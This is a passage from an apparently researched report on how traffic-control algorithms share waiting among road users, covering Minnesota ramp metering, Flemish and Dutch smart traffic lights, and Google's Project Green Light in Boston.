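| Motorway speed | down 14% (7 mph) |
| Unpredictability of motorway travel time | up 91% |
| Average wait on the ramp | down 2.3 minutes |
| Crashes, adjusted for season | up 26% |

The time saved on the motorway and the time lost on the ramp almost cancel out. Cambridge Systematics estimated that metering saved the region 25,121 hours of ordinary travel time a year, worth $247,000, which is under 1% of the estimated annual benefit of $40 million. Nearly all the benefit came from avoiding 2.6 million hours of unexpected delay, worth $25 million, and 1,041 crashes, worth $18 million. If the aim is to minimise total waiting, the old system was barely better than no meters. However, the estimate was deliberately cautious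 and left out the extra congestion that appeared on motorways beyond the metered area.

The crash figure depends heavily on the seasonal adjustment. Crashes on metered motorways rose from 261 to 476, but judging by past years, darker evenings and worse weather would have raised them to 377 anyway. The other 99 crashes are the 26% increase over that expected figure. Some of them may be due to the suddenness of the change, since focus-group participants said local drivers had grown used to meters and didn't know how to merge without them. It is credible that metering reduces crashes, because eight studies of metering elsewhere found an average reduction of 32%. The annual total of 1,041 is less certain because it is extrapolated from five unusual weeks.

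### Short trips and long ones

The average wait was 2.3 minutes, but the dispute started over waits of 20 minutes. The evaluation's formal objectives covered safety, travel time, pollution, cost and public opinion, but not how the delay was shared among drivers, though some of the data are relevant to that. Only 54% of peak travellers in the test corridors routinely met a working meter. The rest started outside the metered area, used bypass lanes for shared cars or passed meters that were flashing yellow, so they benefited from faster motorway traffic without waiting. Survey respondents with the longest trips, starting furthest from the centre, were the most likely to think that the shutdown had made traffic worse.

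A separate analysis, *Ramp Meters on Trial* (Levinson, Zhang and colleagues, 2002), included equity among its measures. It found that on Route 169 northbound in the afternoon peak, metering helped trips of more than three exits at the expense of shorter ones. A later paper, also titled *Ramp Meters on Trial* (Levinson and Zhang, 2006), extended the comparison to several motorways. It concluded that metering generally helped the motorway itself but might not shorten whole trips once delay on the ramps was counted, which fits the tiny saving in the official figures.

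Zhang and Levinson, in *Estimation of Demand Response to Ramp Metering*, found that metering also led people to put off short non-work trips until the meters were off, while the shutdown discouraged long non-work trips at peak times. Measurements of the queue therefore leave out people who postponed a trip to avoid it.

Most drivers in the four corridors wanted the system modified, and their share rose from about 60% to 70% during the shutdown. Support for returning to the old rules fell from about 20% to 10%, and support for leaving the meters off stayed at about 20%.

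### A cap on the wait

MnDOT turned the meters back on in December 2000 under interim rules, with faster release rates, shorter hours and some meters left off. Traffic flow and safety didn't return to their earlier levels. But the share of commuters who wanted a complete shutdown fell from 21% in 2000 to about 14% in 2001. The US Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002) attributes this drop to the limits on waiting.

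In 2002 MnDOT launched an automated system with explicit waiting caps, which also appear in Dutch city policy. No one was to wait more than four minutes on a local ramp, or two on a ramp joining two motorways, according to MnDOT's *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study*. Cambridge Systematics' focus groups had called waits of two to five minutes very acceptable. It is unclear whether the four-minute cap is a legal requirement. *Improving Minneapolis/St. Paul's Ramp Metering System for Smoother Traffic Flow*, a summary from the state's Local Road Research Board (LRRB), attributes it to "Minnesota law" in one place and to MnDOT policy in another. MnDOT lists it as an aim.

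The rule that applied the cap was called stratified zone metering. Its basic steps were as follows:

1. Detectors measure traffic, and the software divides the motorway into zones.
2. For each zone, the software works out how many cars the ramps can add without more traffic entering than leaving.
3. It shares that number among the zone's ramps in proportion to demand, as Geroliminis (2011), in *Dynamic-Zone-Based Coordinated Ramp Metering with Queue Constraint*, explains.
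4. It estimates the queue on each ramp and sets a minimum release rate that keeps the wait within the limit.
5. If a ramp's share is below its minimum, the minimum applies.

In simplified form, the minimum release rate is

$$r_{\min}=\frac{\text{cars in the queue}}{\text{maximum wait}}.$$

Suppose 100 cars a minute can leave a motorway zone and 70 are already arriving on the motorway, which leaves room for 30 from the ramps. If three ramps have demands of 20, 15 and 10 cars a minute, each may release two-thirds of its demand, so the second ramp may release 10. But if 48 cars are queuing there, a four-minute limit on waiting requires $48/4=12$ a minute. The meter releases 12, and unless another ramp can release fewer, more cars enter the zone than can leave it.

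The result depends on an accurate queue estimate. If the detectors register only 36 of the 48 cars, the calculated minimum drops to 9 a minute, the meter stays at 10, and the last driver waits 4.8 minutes. If they register 60, the meter releases 15 cars a minute, three more than needed, onto a crowded road.

### What the cap cost

Michalopoulos, Xin and Hourdos (2005), in *Evaluation and Improvement of the Stratified Ramp Metering Algorithm Through Microscopic Simulation*, found that the new rule greatly reduced ramp delays and queues compared with the old one, which favoured the motorway. But according to *Improving Minnesota's Stratified Ramp Control Strategy*, early evaluations also showed that the "restrictive" four-minute cap had compromised motorway performance. The interim results from 2001 can't show how large that loss was, because they predate the automated system and combine the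 effects of faster release, shorter hours and fewer meters.

Later work suggests that part of the loss came from poor measurement. In simulations completed in 2007, researchers refined the minimum release rate and the queue estimates, which cut total travel time by nearly 5% and reduced ramp delays while keeping the four-minute limit. LRRB credits the gain largely to more accurate queue estimates. MnDOT put off adopting the changes while it waited for research on a method based on traffic density. There was also some concern that the changes would make the system harder to monitor.

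Density, the number of vehicles per mile of lane, warns of congestion better than flow, the number passing a point, because the same flow can mean sparse traffic at 60 mph or a near-jam at 20. *A Dynamic-Zone-Based Coordinated Ramp-Metering Algorithm With Queue Constraints for Minnesota's Freeways* reports that, in a simulation of a 12-mile stretch with 17 ramps, its algorithm produced 8% less total delay than the stratified rule without exceeding the maximum wait.

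MnDOT then tried a density-based system on Highway 100. Congestion delays in October and November 2012 were 48% lower than a year earlier, although traffic had grown by almost 3%, according to the Star Tribune's *The Drive* (2015). By the following spring the reduction was only 17%, and other corridors improved less. These figures compare different years on one road, so weather or roadworks could account for some of the difference.

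### The rule in force now

The density-based approach has replaced stratified zone metering. *Maximum Throughput Ramp Metering Algorithm with Field Testing*, Levin's funding proposal for 2027, calls the current algorithm "k-adaptive", where k is engineers' usual symbol for density. The limits on waits are still four minutes and two minutes. According to MnDOT's *Ramp meters*, the metropolitan area has 433 meters. Each adjusts its timing every 30 seconds using a fixed rule, without machine learning. Engineers set the maximum wait separately for each meter, and operators can override the automatic timing.

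Because of the cap, meters often release cars faster when the motorway is most congested, as the ramps are full and the wait is nearing the limit. MnDOT also leaves some of the busiest ramps unmetered because it couldn't meter them effectively without exceeding the limit, so drivers using them avoid the wait that drivers on quieter ramps face.

Outsiders can check more in Minnesota than in Sydney because MnDOT's control software is open source and its motorway detector counts are public. However, the software applies the cap to an estimated wait, so a proper audit would still have to time real queues, as the consultants did in 2000.

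Levin, an engineer at the University of Minnesota, proposes replacing the ramp-metering algorithm on one motorway in 2028 with a version of Max-Pressure, the queue-based method also simulated at Esslingen. In simulations, it produced higher motorway speeds and throughput than the current rule. The planned road test would measure speed, congestion, energy use and emissions. It should also record the longest ramp waits, because neglecting them discredited the original system.

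### Sharing delay among ramps

A cap protects the driver who would otherwise wait longest but does not control how waits below it are distributed. In *Balancing Efficiency and Equity of Ramp Meters*, Zhang and Levinson found that minimising unweighted total travel time gives the most efficient but least equitable result. They proposed minimising a weighted total instead, in which a minute on the ramp counts for more the longer a driver has already waited.

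A newer proposal makes neighbouring ramps share the burden. Riehl, Alami Badissi and colleagues (2026), in *C-EQ-ALINEA*, extend ALINEA, a widely used controller that adjusts each ramp separately. The inflow $q_n$ allowed from ramp $n$ at step $k$ becomes

$$q_n[k]=q_n[k-1]+K(\hat o-o_n[k])+K_c\Big(\sum_j w_jq_j[k]-q_n[k]\Big).$$

The first two terms are ordinary ALINEA. They raise the inflow when $o_n$, the share of time that vehicles cover the motorway detector, is below its target $\hat o$, and lower it when $o_n$ is above. The last term pulls the ramp's inflow towards an average of its neighbours' inflows, weighted towards nearer ramps. $K$ and $K_c$ set the strength of the two adjustments.

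Riehl and colleagues simulated Amsterdam's 32-kilometre A10 ring road, with 20 entry ramps, and averaged ten runs.

| Measure | No meters | ALINEA | C-EQ-ALINEA, one neighbour each way | C-EQ-ALINEA, three each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay across ramps | 283 s | 179 s | 157 s | 125 s |
| Average delay at the worst ramp | 550 s | 330 s | 272 s | 259 s |
| Gini index across ramps | 0.264 | 0.235 | 0.199 | 0.189 |
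| Vehicles entering | 44,994 | 44,812 | 43,749 | 40,798 |

Riehl and colleagues describe throughput as preserved, but the last row shows that with three neighbours each way, about 4,000 (9%) fewer vehicles entered than under ALINEA. This weakens the most impressive result, because if those vehicles were still queuing to get in, the averages may leave out some of the longest waits. The version with one neighbour each way is more convincing because it improves all three delay measures while admitting only 2% fewer vehicles.

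The method also equalises inflows rather than waits, so a busy ramp beside quiet ones could end up with a longer queue. It assumes that every ramp has room for its queue, although many don't. It has no equivalent of Minnesota's cap, and nobody has tested it on a real road.

### Switching a system off as an audit

The shutdown didn't cause the catastrophe that engineers had predicted, but it did lead to slower, less predictable journeys and more crashes, which weakened the case for removing the meters for good. It also captured changes in when people travelled, which a simulation with fixed demand would have missed. The auditors didn't need to understand the control software, because they could observe its effects directly. The data remained useful for years. Zhang and Levinson's *Ramp metering and freeway bottleneck capacity* uses records from 27 bottlenecks to show that metering increased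 the traffic they could carry.

The experiment compared only the old settings with no metering, so it couldn't identify the best maximum wait. Most drivers wanted something between the two. A test like this also has to run long enough for traffic to settle into a new pattern, but every extra week exposes more people to the risks. There were 99 more crashes during the experiment than expected for the season.

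Those risks would be far greater on a power grid. With the meters off, cars join the motorway as they arrive, and MnDOT could have restored the lights at any time. If a grid operator stopped load shedding during a shortage, the whole network could collapse. In a hospital, switching off a triage score doesn't create beds. Staff would still have to choose among patients, so the test would compare the score with their judgement, and turning it back on wouldn't undo the harm to a patient who went without care. An auditor could instead run alternative rules on past records. Where software only advises, as with a discharge forecast, a hospital could also withhold the advice from some wards and compare the results.

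## Dutch and Flemish smart traffic lights: priorities written down and registered

Authorities in the Netherlands and in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium, have written down which kinds of road user should go first, whereas Minnesota's cap protects whoever has waited longest at a ramp, whatever they are driving. The Dutch and Flemish rules cover *intelligente verkeersregelinstallaties*, or iVRIs, which are traffic lights that exchange data with phones and vehicles. Dutch public bodies describe these lights in a national register of algorithms, so outsiders can compare their disclosures.

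### Loops, buttons and apps

According to Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Algoritme intelligente verkeersregel installatie*, an iVRI supplements the usual detector loops and push buttons with messages from navigation apps and on-board computers to detect approaching traffic earlier. If a cyclist riding at 18 km/h sends a message from 150 metres away, the light has 30 seconds to prepare. The data-protection firm Privacy Company notes in a memo for road authorities that this exchange of messages takes place within a geofence, a small marked-off area.

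Software then decides who gets the next green light. The Flemish government's policy framework of February 2022, *Regelstrategie intelligente verkeersregelinstallaties*, describes an algorithm that simulates a few promising signal sequences in real time, compares them and picks one. Only some manufacturers use AI for this.

Priority requests can override that choice. An ambulance with its siren on gets absolute priority, so the light stops conflicting traffic and clears the junction for it. With conditional priority, the light may shorten a red or extend a green, but the vehicle might still have to stop. Flanders gives conditional priority to trams and buses on major corridors with their own lanes, and to lorries carrying dangerous goods through town centres, so that the lorries leave quickly.

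The terms of priority vary between authorities. The Dutch city of Eindhoven gives "absolute" priority to buses on its high-quality lines (HOV), except when that would make anyone else wait longer than the maximum. Its ordinary city buses get priority only when they are on time or late.

### Weights for each road user in Flanders

The Flemish ranking is called STOP, after the Dutch words for walking, cycling, public transport and private cars. For traffic lights, the government puts walking and cycling on the same level. The Department of Mobility and Public Works published the framework, drawing on the mobility minister's policy for 2019–2024. It is guidance, and the department says it is desirable for cities with their own lights to follow it.

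The aim is to minimise the weighted sum of everyone's lost time, along with the number of stops. The priority weights apply to people rather than vehicles, so a bus with 21 passengers at a weight of 3 counts for 63. An annex gives example weights for four kinds of area. These are the starting values:

| Area | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Public transport | Cars | Freight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town centre or school area | 9 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
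| Low-emission zone | 9 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Countryside | 7 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Industrial area or port | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The weights also depend on the route. At a busy crossing, the weights for pedestrians and cyclists rise to 12 in a town centre and 15 in a low-emission zone. The weight for freight rises to 12 on a regional road through a port. The framework names suburbs as a fifth kind of area, but the annex has no weights for them.

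Suppose 20 cars carrying 24 people and an ordinary bus carrying 21 approach a town-centre junction where six pedestrians and five cyclists are waiting to cross. Each second of delay adds $11\times9=99$ points if the people crossing wait and $24\times1+21\times3=87$ if the people on the road wait. If each group would have to wait equally long for the other, the people crossing go first, although the people on the road outnumber them four to one.

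Small changes in the setting reverse the result:

| Setting | Crossing | Road | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town centre, as above | 99 | 87 | Crossing |
| Everyone weighted equally | 11 | 45 | Road |
| Main road classed as a regional road | 99 | 135 | Road |
| Bus belongs to the core network | 99 | 339 | Road |
| Same traffic in a port | 66 | 135 | Road |
| Six pedestrians recorded as one | 54 | 87 | Road |

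The last row raises a practical problem. As in Sydney, push buttons can't count how many people are waiting, and the Flemish government acknowledges that it has too few counts of pedestrians and cyclists. It suggests estimating their numbers by time of day where the light can't count them. Without a good estimate, the light is most likely to undercount the groups with the highest weights.

A pedestrian counts 9 times as much as a car occupant in a town centre and twice as much in a port. The break-even weight in the Sydney experiment, 2.42, lies between the two. These are political choices, and the department deserves credit for putting numbers on them. But the main text gives passengers on core-network buses a weight of 12 in town centres, while the annex gives them 15. This difference can change who goes first. If 33 pedestrians were waiting at the example junction, worth 297 points, they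 would go before the road traffic with a bus passenger weight of 12 (276 points for the road) and after it with a weight of 15 (339 points).

Suppliers also have a lot of freedom. The government calls the scale in its tables linear and lets suppliers replace it with a logarithmic or exponential one, as long as the underlying logic stays the same. Suppose a supplier replaces each weight $w$ with $\log_2(1+w)$. Pedestrians and cyclists then count for about 3.3 each, bus passengers for 2 and car occupants for 1. The order of the groups is unchanged, but the crossing now scores about 37 and the road 66, so the road goes first. Outsiders would have trouble discovering this because suppliers treat their methods as trade secrets. The government says it is almost impossible to find out how these methods work.

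### Bad weather and soft limits

According to the framework, minimising a weighted sum with only safety constraints often gives green to the main directions throughout rush hour and leaves quieter ones waiting until the peak is over. The government therefore adds waiting limits of 60 seconds at busy pedestrian crossings, 45 on cycle highways, 30 for core-network buses and 120 for traffic on most main and local roads.

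In heavy rain, snow or hail, the limit falls to 30 seconds at busy crossings and 35 on cycle highways. Pedestrians and cyclists are also supposed to get higher weights in such weather, but the framework gives no figures. According to the framework, the technology wasn't mature enough to deliver weather priority in 2021.

All these limits are soft, so a light should try to stay within them but may exceed them, for example in a very busy rush hour. The government suggests making a person's weight grow with every second past the limit. That would stop a small group from waiting indefinitely, but how soon they got a green light would depend on how fast the weight grew, which the framework does not specify.

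### Eindhoven's caps and order of precedence

Gemeente Eindhoven's *Nota verkeerslichten 2024* (2024), the city's traffic-light policy, uses waiting times rather than weights. It limits waits to 80 seconds for pedestrians and cyclists at junctions inside the ring road and 110 seconds for everyone else, including drivers inside the ring and all road users on or outside it.

On top of the caps, Eindhoven sets target average waits for the routes it considers most important:

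| Road user | Target average wait |
|---|---|
| HOV buses, and city buses running late | 10 s |
| Cars going straight on along the ring | 20 s |
| Cars going straight on along main radial roads outside the ring | 30 s |
| Cars going straight on along main radial roads inside the ring | 45 s |
| Cyclists on main routes | 40 s for the first to arrive |
| Pedestrians in the centre, on walking routes inside the ring and at major shopping centres | 40 s for the first to arrive |

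The target wait for cyclists is twice as long as the one for drivers on the ring, but the two are measured differently. The detectors can't count cyclists or pedestrians individually, so the city times only the first person to arrive at a red light, who waits longest. For cars, it averages the waits of all drivers who get through on green. If four more cyclists arrive evenly over the first one's 40-second wait, the five of them wait $(40+4\times20)/5=24$ seconds on average.

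When a junction can't meet all its targets, engineers follow an order of precedence:

| | Inside the ring | On the ring | Outside the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency services | Emergency services | Emergency services |
| 2 | HOV buses | Cars going straight on along the ring | HOV buses |
| 3 | Pedestrians in the centre and on walking routes | HOV buses | Pedestrians at two shopping centres |
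| 4 | Cyclists on main routes | Cyclists on main routes | Cyclists on main routes |
| 5 | City buses | City buses | Cars on main radial roads and to park-and-ride sites |
| 6 | Construction lorries | Cars on radial roads outside the ring | City buses |
| 7 | Cars on radial roads inside the ring | Cars on radial roads inside the ring | Construction lorries |
| 8 | | Construction lorries | |

Eindhoven's general mobility policy puts pedestrians first, then cyclists, public transport and cars, except on the main car routes. But its traffic-light policy puts HOV buses ahead of pedestrians. The city argues that a bus doesn't come in every signal cycle, so pedestrians and cyclists hardly notice, whereas the reverse order would slow the buses considerably. That is reasonable if buses are infrequent, and the city could check it by comparing pedestrian waits in cycles with and without a bus.

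The priority order for the ring doesn't include pedestrians. They have the 110-second cap there but no target, so an engineer who has to choose between goals has no written reason to bring their green forward. Drivers on the ring have the shortest target of any car route.

The council adopted the previous traffic-light policy in 2009. DTV Consultants prepared the new one for the municipality, which describes it as an elaboration of existing policy. The document doesn't name anyone who adopted the new figures. The council did adopt a wider mobility master plan in March 2024, according to the city's official gazette, Gemeenteblad (2025). According to a note in the traffic-light policy, its list of priorities for each junction has been out of date since that plan. The policy refers readers to a spreadsheet in the same municipal folder for the current pedestrian locations.

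The pedestrian caps are also inconsistent, since one table sets 80 seconds inside the ring while the section on pedestrians gives 110 seconds without mentioning an exception. Waits may exceed the cap because of emergency vehicles or at junctions where the city deliberately holds cars back. If a junction still misses its cap or targets after engineers have tried changing the timing, the layout or nearby routes, the city can rebuild it or accept the result.

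Most of this happens without smart control. Eindhoven installs only iVRI hardware, but most of its new lights are "iVRI ready", with the extra functions switched off. The city wants proof that the new software performs better than its existing programs before switching.

### One kind of light, three labels

In the national Algorithm Register, public bodies can list a system as high-risk AI (a legal category in the EU's AI Act), as an "impactful" algorithm or under "other algorithms". They disagree about which category iVRIs belong in.

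The province of Zeeland lists its smart traffic lights under high-risk AI in its Algorithm Register entry, *Intelligent Traffic Control Installation (iVRI) at traffic lights*, although it expects a low impact because people may not notice much of the gain in efficiency. The province explains that a bus counts for more than a car and that several cars may count for more than one lorry, but gives no weights. It names as a disadvantage that it can adjust the settings slightly less directly than with older lights. *Voorbeelden van beleidsmatige inzet van iVRI's*, from the Dutch infrastructure knowledge centre CROW, lists Zeeland's goals as emergency response times, tight bus timetables, cycling in towns and freight to the ports.

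Venlo, a city in the south-east, also registered its traffic lights as high-risk AI. Its entry in the Algorithm Register, *Algorithm (Intelligent) Traffic Control Installation (I-VRI) at traffic lights*, last changed in January 2026. It stands out in the group because it attributes the lights' decisions to machine learning, "usually" reinforcement learning, and states that they get a little smarter every day. Venlo doesn't disclose the reward, which determined whose waiting counted in the Melbourne simulations, or whether the lights keep learning on the street or learned beforehand. One of its two suppliers, Royal HaskoningDHV, also supplies Zeeland, whose entry doesn't mention learning. Venlo's claim about machine learning may be accurate, but it is too vague to show how much of the decision a learned model makes.

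Rijswijk, near The Hague, also uses Royal HaskoningDHV, and much of its description matches Zeeland's. Yet the Algorithm Register's *Intelligent Traffic Control System (iVRI) at traffic lights*, updated in August 2026, lists Rijswijk's lights as only "impactful". The Algorithm Register's *Intelligent traffic control installation (iVRI) and/or -VRI-ready* gives the same label to lights in the Westfields area, which engineers can control from Eindhoven's traffic centre. In that entry, the owner calls the impact low and reports that it has assessed neither data protection nor human rights.

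Amsterdam's register entry is the emptiest. The Algorithm Register's *Intelligent traffic control installation (iVRI)* lists the city's lights under "other algorithms" with a low impact, and the fields for human intervention, risk management and data are blank. Its status has been "out of use" since at least September 2025, with no explanation of what, if anything, replaced the system.

Oss, in Noord-Brabant, also chose "other algorithms", although its text closely resembles Venlo's. In the machine-translated English version of its Algorithm Register entry, *(intelligent) Traffic Control Installation*, Oss promises to handle traffic in a "safe and fair manner", which it explains as a logical sequence in which people don't wait for nothing. That is a modest idea of fairness, because a light can meet it and still give one group most of the green time.

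The labels differ partly because each public body classifies its own systems, as the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Still, some labels are hard to defend. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2025) defines impactful algorithms as those with a direct effect on citizens or businesses. Oss itself writes that its algorithm determines how long each road user has to wait, which is surely a direct effect.

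Zeeland and Venlo list only one impact assessment, for data protection, as does the province of Zuid-Holland's entry in the Algorithm Register. This kind of assessment examines what happens to personal data, so it can't show whether pedestrians wait three times as long as drivers. Zuid-Holland does at least tell people to send objections to its legal department. The register is also incomplete, since participation was voluntary when Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* reported that most municipalities weren't publishing their risky algorithms.

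### What the privacy regulator found

The record is poor even on data protection. In March 2024 the Dutch privacy regulator wrote to the infrastructure minister after finding that one unnamed municipality was using iVRIs "anything but carefully". According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Opvolging eerdere brief over VerkeersRegelInstallaties en mogelijke verwerking van persoonsgegevens* (2024), the municipality couldn't properly answer questions about which personal data the system collected, why it needed them, who processed them or who was legally responsible. The regulator strongly suspected the same problem elsewhere and had already warned the minister's predecessor in June 2021.

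According to a later report of a conversation between the regulator and the ministry, published by CROW, the provinces and the national association of municipalities also seemed to lack this knowledge. That matters for fairness as well as privacy, because an authority that doesn't know which messages reach its traffic lights can't tell which road users the lights are counting.

The regulator worried mainly that the apps can map whole journeys, with dates, times and speeds, and that someone could identify the traveller from them. It insisted that road authorities need a basis in specific legislation to process such data. The register entries are inconsistent about whether the data can identify people. Venlo maintains that nobody can trace the position messages to a person, while Zeeland labels the data from phones and on-board computers as potentially traceable.

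### Greens for people with the app

In 2020, ethical hackers showed that they could make a cycling app's system detect approaching bicycles that didn't exist. Its operators took it offline and rebuilt it, according to DutchNews' *App to give cyclists faster green lights at junctions* (2026). False requests are a fairness problem because green time is limited. Faking ten cyclists in a Flemish town centre adds 90 points to one side of the calculation, more than a real bus with 21 passengers does. A 2024 demonstration showed that people could switch some older lights remotely with the radio signals meant for emergency vehicles, and those lights will stay in service until 2030.

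Dutch provinces launched a free app, *Da's zo gefietst!* ("That's an easy ride!"), in April 2026. It signals to the traffic light that a cyclist is approaching, and the light may turn green sooner or stay green a little longer. Zuid-Holland's transport chief compared it to pressing the request button while still moving. Five provinces built the app and three more are connected to it. It works at smart traffic lights (iVRIs) across the country, which has a few thousand of them.

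The case for the app is that it gives traffic lights information they lack about cyclists, whom official policy wants to favour. Drivers already send such data through their navigation systems, but the Flemish government noted in 2022 that few cyclists or pedestrians continuously used anything similar. Cyclists without the app can also benefit, because anyone riding alongside a user gets the same green light.

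But a cyclist who arrives alone without the app gets no early request. That may leave out children without phones, people who can't afford a data plan and people who don't want to share their location. The running app becomes a proxy for a cyclist, so a light that relied on it for counting would give ten cyclists with two active phones 18 points instead of 90. Pedestrians get nothing from a cycling app, although they share the top rank in Flanders.

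The makers say that the app's contact with each light is temporary and that nobody can trace it to a user or device. This doesn't fully answer the regulator's concern about the records an app can keep of a whole trip. This app's users earn points for each ride, which they can exchange for discounts, vouchers or donations to charity.

Good detectors reduce the advantage of having the app. Eindhoven's standard design for cyclists includes a loop at the stop line, a second detector further back and a push button. Every cyclist who passes the far detector makes an early request, with or without a phone. This treats people on the same cycle path more equally than the app does, but the city has to install and maintain the equipment at every junction.

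### Does anyone time the waits?

Flanders' written policy is that road authorities should evaluate their traffic lights every year in measurable units. One question it suggests is whether pedestrians, cyclists and public transport passengers lose markedly less time than drivers. This is close to a proper test of the STOP ranking, but a light could fail it only if "markedly" were defined as a number.

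Eindhoven measures its lights continuously, analyses the results every quarter and plans a quick check of each light about once every five years, or 36 checks a year. If a light falls outside its limits, engineers are supposed to investigate further. Complaints can also trigger a check, and the city aims to reply within two weeks. Regular checks are useful because a light's performance declines by about 3% a year if nobody retunes it, according to a 2014 study by the consultancy MuConsult that the city cites.

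But neither policy requires the authority to publish the results. In November 2025, more than a year and a half after Eindhoven issued its targets, the local cyclists' union, Fietsersbond Eindhoven, was still calling for clearer, measurable requirements and for monitoring and evaluation. Its *Meer fietser in de regeling* (2025) also proposes that cyclists help give access to data on complaints and how the city handles them.

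The union could check some of Eindhoven's limits itself by timing waits. A cyclist who is first to reach a red light inside the ring and waits 95 seconds has found a breach of the cap, unless an exception applies. Checking the 40-second average takes more work. If waits at a junction have a standard deviation of 20 seconds, volunteers would need to time about 100 waits, spread over the day, to estimate the average to within four seconds. The Flemish weights are much harder to check this way, because long pedestrian waits might come from the weights, from the supplier's scale or from a button that counted a crowd as one person.

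## Google's signal-timing advice in Boston

In 2024, Boston began using Project Green Light, a Google Research service that proposes new timings for existing traffic lights. Google launched it in 2023 to cut emissions from stop-and-go driving and offers it free to cities. The proposals account only for vehicles, so Boston leaves its engineers to consider everyone else during their review, unlike Flemish and Dutch authorities, which write down whose waiting counts most.

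### From phone movements to a five-second change

Green Light uses anonymised movement data from phones running Google Maps and needs no detectors in the road. A machine-learning model infers that there is a junction where cars repeatedly slow and stop, then works out the timing of its lights, according to Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* For example, if groups of cars set off every 90 seconds, the cycle probably lasts 90 seconds. Google Research's *Green Light* lists the other settings that the software infers, including how the lights divide green time and whether they are coordinated with neighbouring lights.

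The software then looks for small changes that would reduce stops and delay. It might move a few seconds from one phase to another, shorten the whole cycle or adjust the offset between two neighbouring lights. One method, described on an engineer's Google Research profile page, *Dotan Emanuel*, coordinates a pair of lights by giving them the same cycle length and finding the offset that minimises travel time and emissions.

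Green Light uses machine learning to produce proposals, which city engineers can accept or reject on a dashboard. A typical one reads "Reduce phase 1 by 5 seconds and add 5 seconds to phase 3." Green Light has no connection to the signal controls, so the lights keep their existing timing until someone at the city enters the new one. Two weeks later, Google reports on the effect and recommends keeping the change or undoing it.

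Scientific American describes Green Light as optimising a single variable, the number of times private vehicles stop. As a fairness criterion, this resembles minimising total waiting time, except that it leaves out everyone who isn't in a car. It is also cruder because, like the reward in the Melbourne simulations, it ignores how long each wait lasts.

### Boston's results

By May 2025 Boston had applied Google's recommendations at 114 junctions. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports 13.5% less delay and 20% fewer unnecessary stops, on average, at the junctions retimed in the second phase of the pilot. The largest reduction in delay it reports is 24%, at Beacham Street and Maffa Way in Charlestown. The city worked with INRIX, a traffic-data company, to evaluate the changes.

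Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former chief of streets, gives a later and franker account in Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*. By then the city had changed more than a quarter of its 900 signals. Delay fell by an average of 13% at modified junctions, and by 27% at several busy ones in the Back Bay neighbourhood. But the city reversed the changes at about a third of locations because they brought no improvement or made things worse.

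Franklin-Hodge doesn't say who measured the later average. He explains that Boston, like many cities, lacks the tools to measure the effects of new timings quickly, and that Green Light provided those measurements. Google therefore both proposed the changes and was the first to assess them. INRIX's involvement makes the 2025 figures more credible, although the city's project page lists Google as a partner in that evaluation too.

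It is also unclear whether the 13% average includes the reversed changes. If it covers only the changes the city kept, the average improvement across all the junctions it retimed is about 9%, since a third of them returned to their old timing. Neither account compares the retimed junctions with similar ones that the city left alone, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Some of Google's recommendations also arose from broken vehicle detectors or wrongly configured signal plans. Fixing those is useful, but it doesn't show that the software finds better timings than a competent engineer would.

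Franklin-Hodge estimates that the changes save drivers tens of thousands of hours a year. They stayed in place at about 150 junctions, so the average saving at each is between 20 minutes and two hours a day for all drivers combined.

The reversals are not a bad sign in themselves. Rottenstreich, Karliner and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Data Driven Detection of Unintentional Changes in Traffic Light Plans*, examined changes in cycle length across 10 cities with more than 9,900 junctions and found that many increased delay. Some of those changes were probably accidental, as the title suggests. A city might never notice such a mistake without a follow-up measurement, but Boston noticed within weeks and could undo it.

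### Missing figures for pedestrians and neighbourhoods

Boston has reported results only for drivers' delay, stops and fuel. Michael Lawrence Evans, the city's director of emerging technology, said the changes would also improve the experience of pedestrians and cyclists, but Axios' *One fix for Boston traffic jams?* (2025) includes no measurements to support this. Nobody appears to have published the effects on pedestrians, or a breakdown of gains and losses by neighbourhood.

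The city has reported where it changed signal timings. Back Bay and Dorchester had the most changes, according to Axios, including several along Columbia Road in Dorchester. These locations are weak evidence of who benefits, because many drivers on a main road live elsewhere, while the people waiting to cross it are more likely to be local. Working out who benefits would require waiting times on each approach and at each crossing, before and after the change, and an estimate of where the people waiting live.

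Figures for each neighbourhood matter in Boston because the risks of walking are already very unequal. MilNeil (2025) reports in *Ambulance Data Reveals That Boston Drivers Are 4 Times More Likely to …* that residents of mostly Black and Latino neighbourhoods are about four times as likely as residents of mostly white ones to be struck by a driver while walking. These data do not concern Green Light, and there is no evidence that its changes have widened or narrowed the gap. But people who tire of waiting for the Walk signal sometimes cross on red, so a longer wait could affect safety as well as convenience.

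### The city's own rules

Boston protects pedestrians through its own standards, not through Google's model. The standards give a 45-foot crosswalk at least 20 seconds of crossing time, however much traffic there is. Someone who steps off the kerb at the start can cross in time at a slow walk of 2.25 feet (0.7 metres) a second. Anyone can check the rule with a stopwatch. If a phase is already at the minimum, an engineer can't take five seconds from it to give drivers more green.

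The crossing-time standard protects people once they are crossing but doesn't limit how long they wait beforehand. Franklin-Hodge gives the example of a busy junction near a train station, where most people are on foot. A longer cycle might improve traffic flow there, but pedestrians would wait longer. The standard would allow this, so an engineer has to notice the problem and reject the recommendation.

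The effect on pedestrians depends on the type of change. Suppose a light has a 90-second cycle with 15 seconds of Walk, and people arrive at random:

| Change | Average wait for Walk |
|---|---|
| None | 31 s |
| New offset, same cycle | 31 s |
| Walk loses five seconds | 36 s |
| Cycle grows to 120 seconds | 46 s |

Adjusting an offset is therefore usually harmless to people using a single crossing, while lengthening the cycle delays each of them by about 15 seconds. If 2,000 people a day used the crossing, their combined delay would be about eight hours a day. That is at least four times what drivers save at an average retimed junction in Boston, although a longer cycle at a very busy junction could save drivers much more than the average. Google's report would cover only the effect on drivers.

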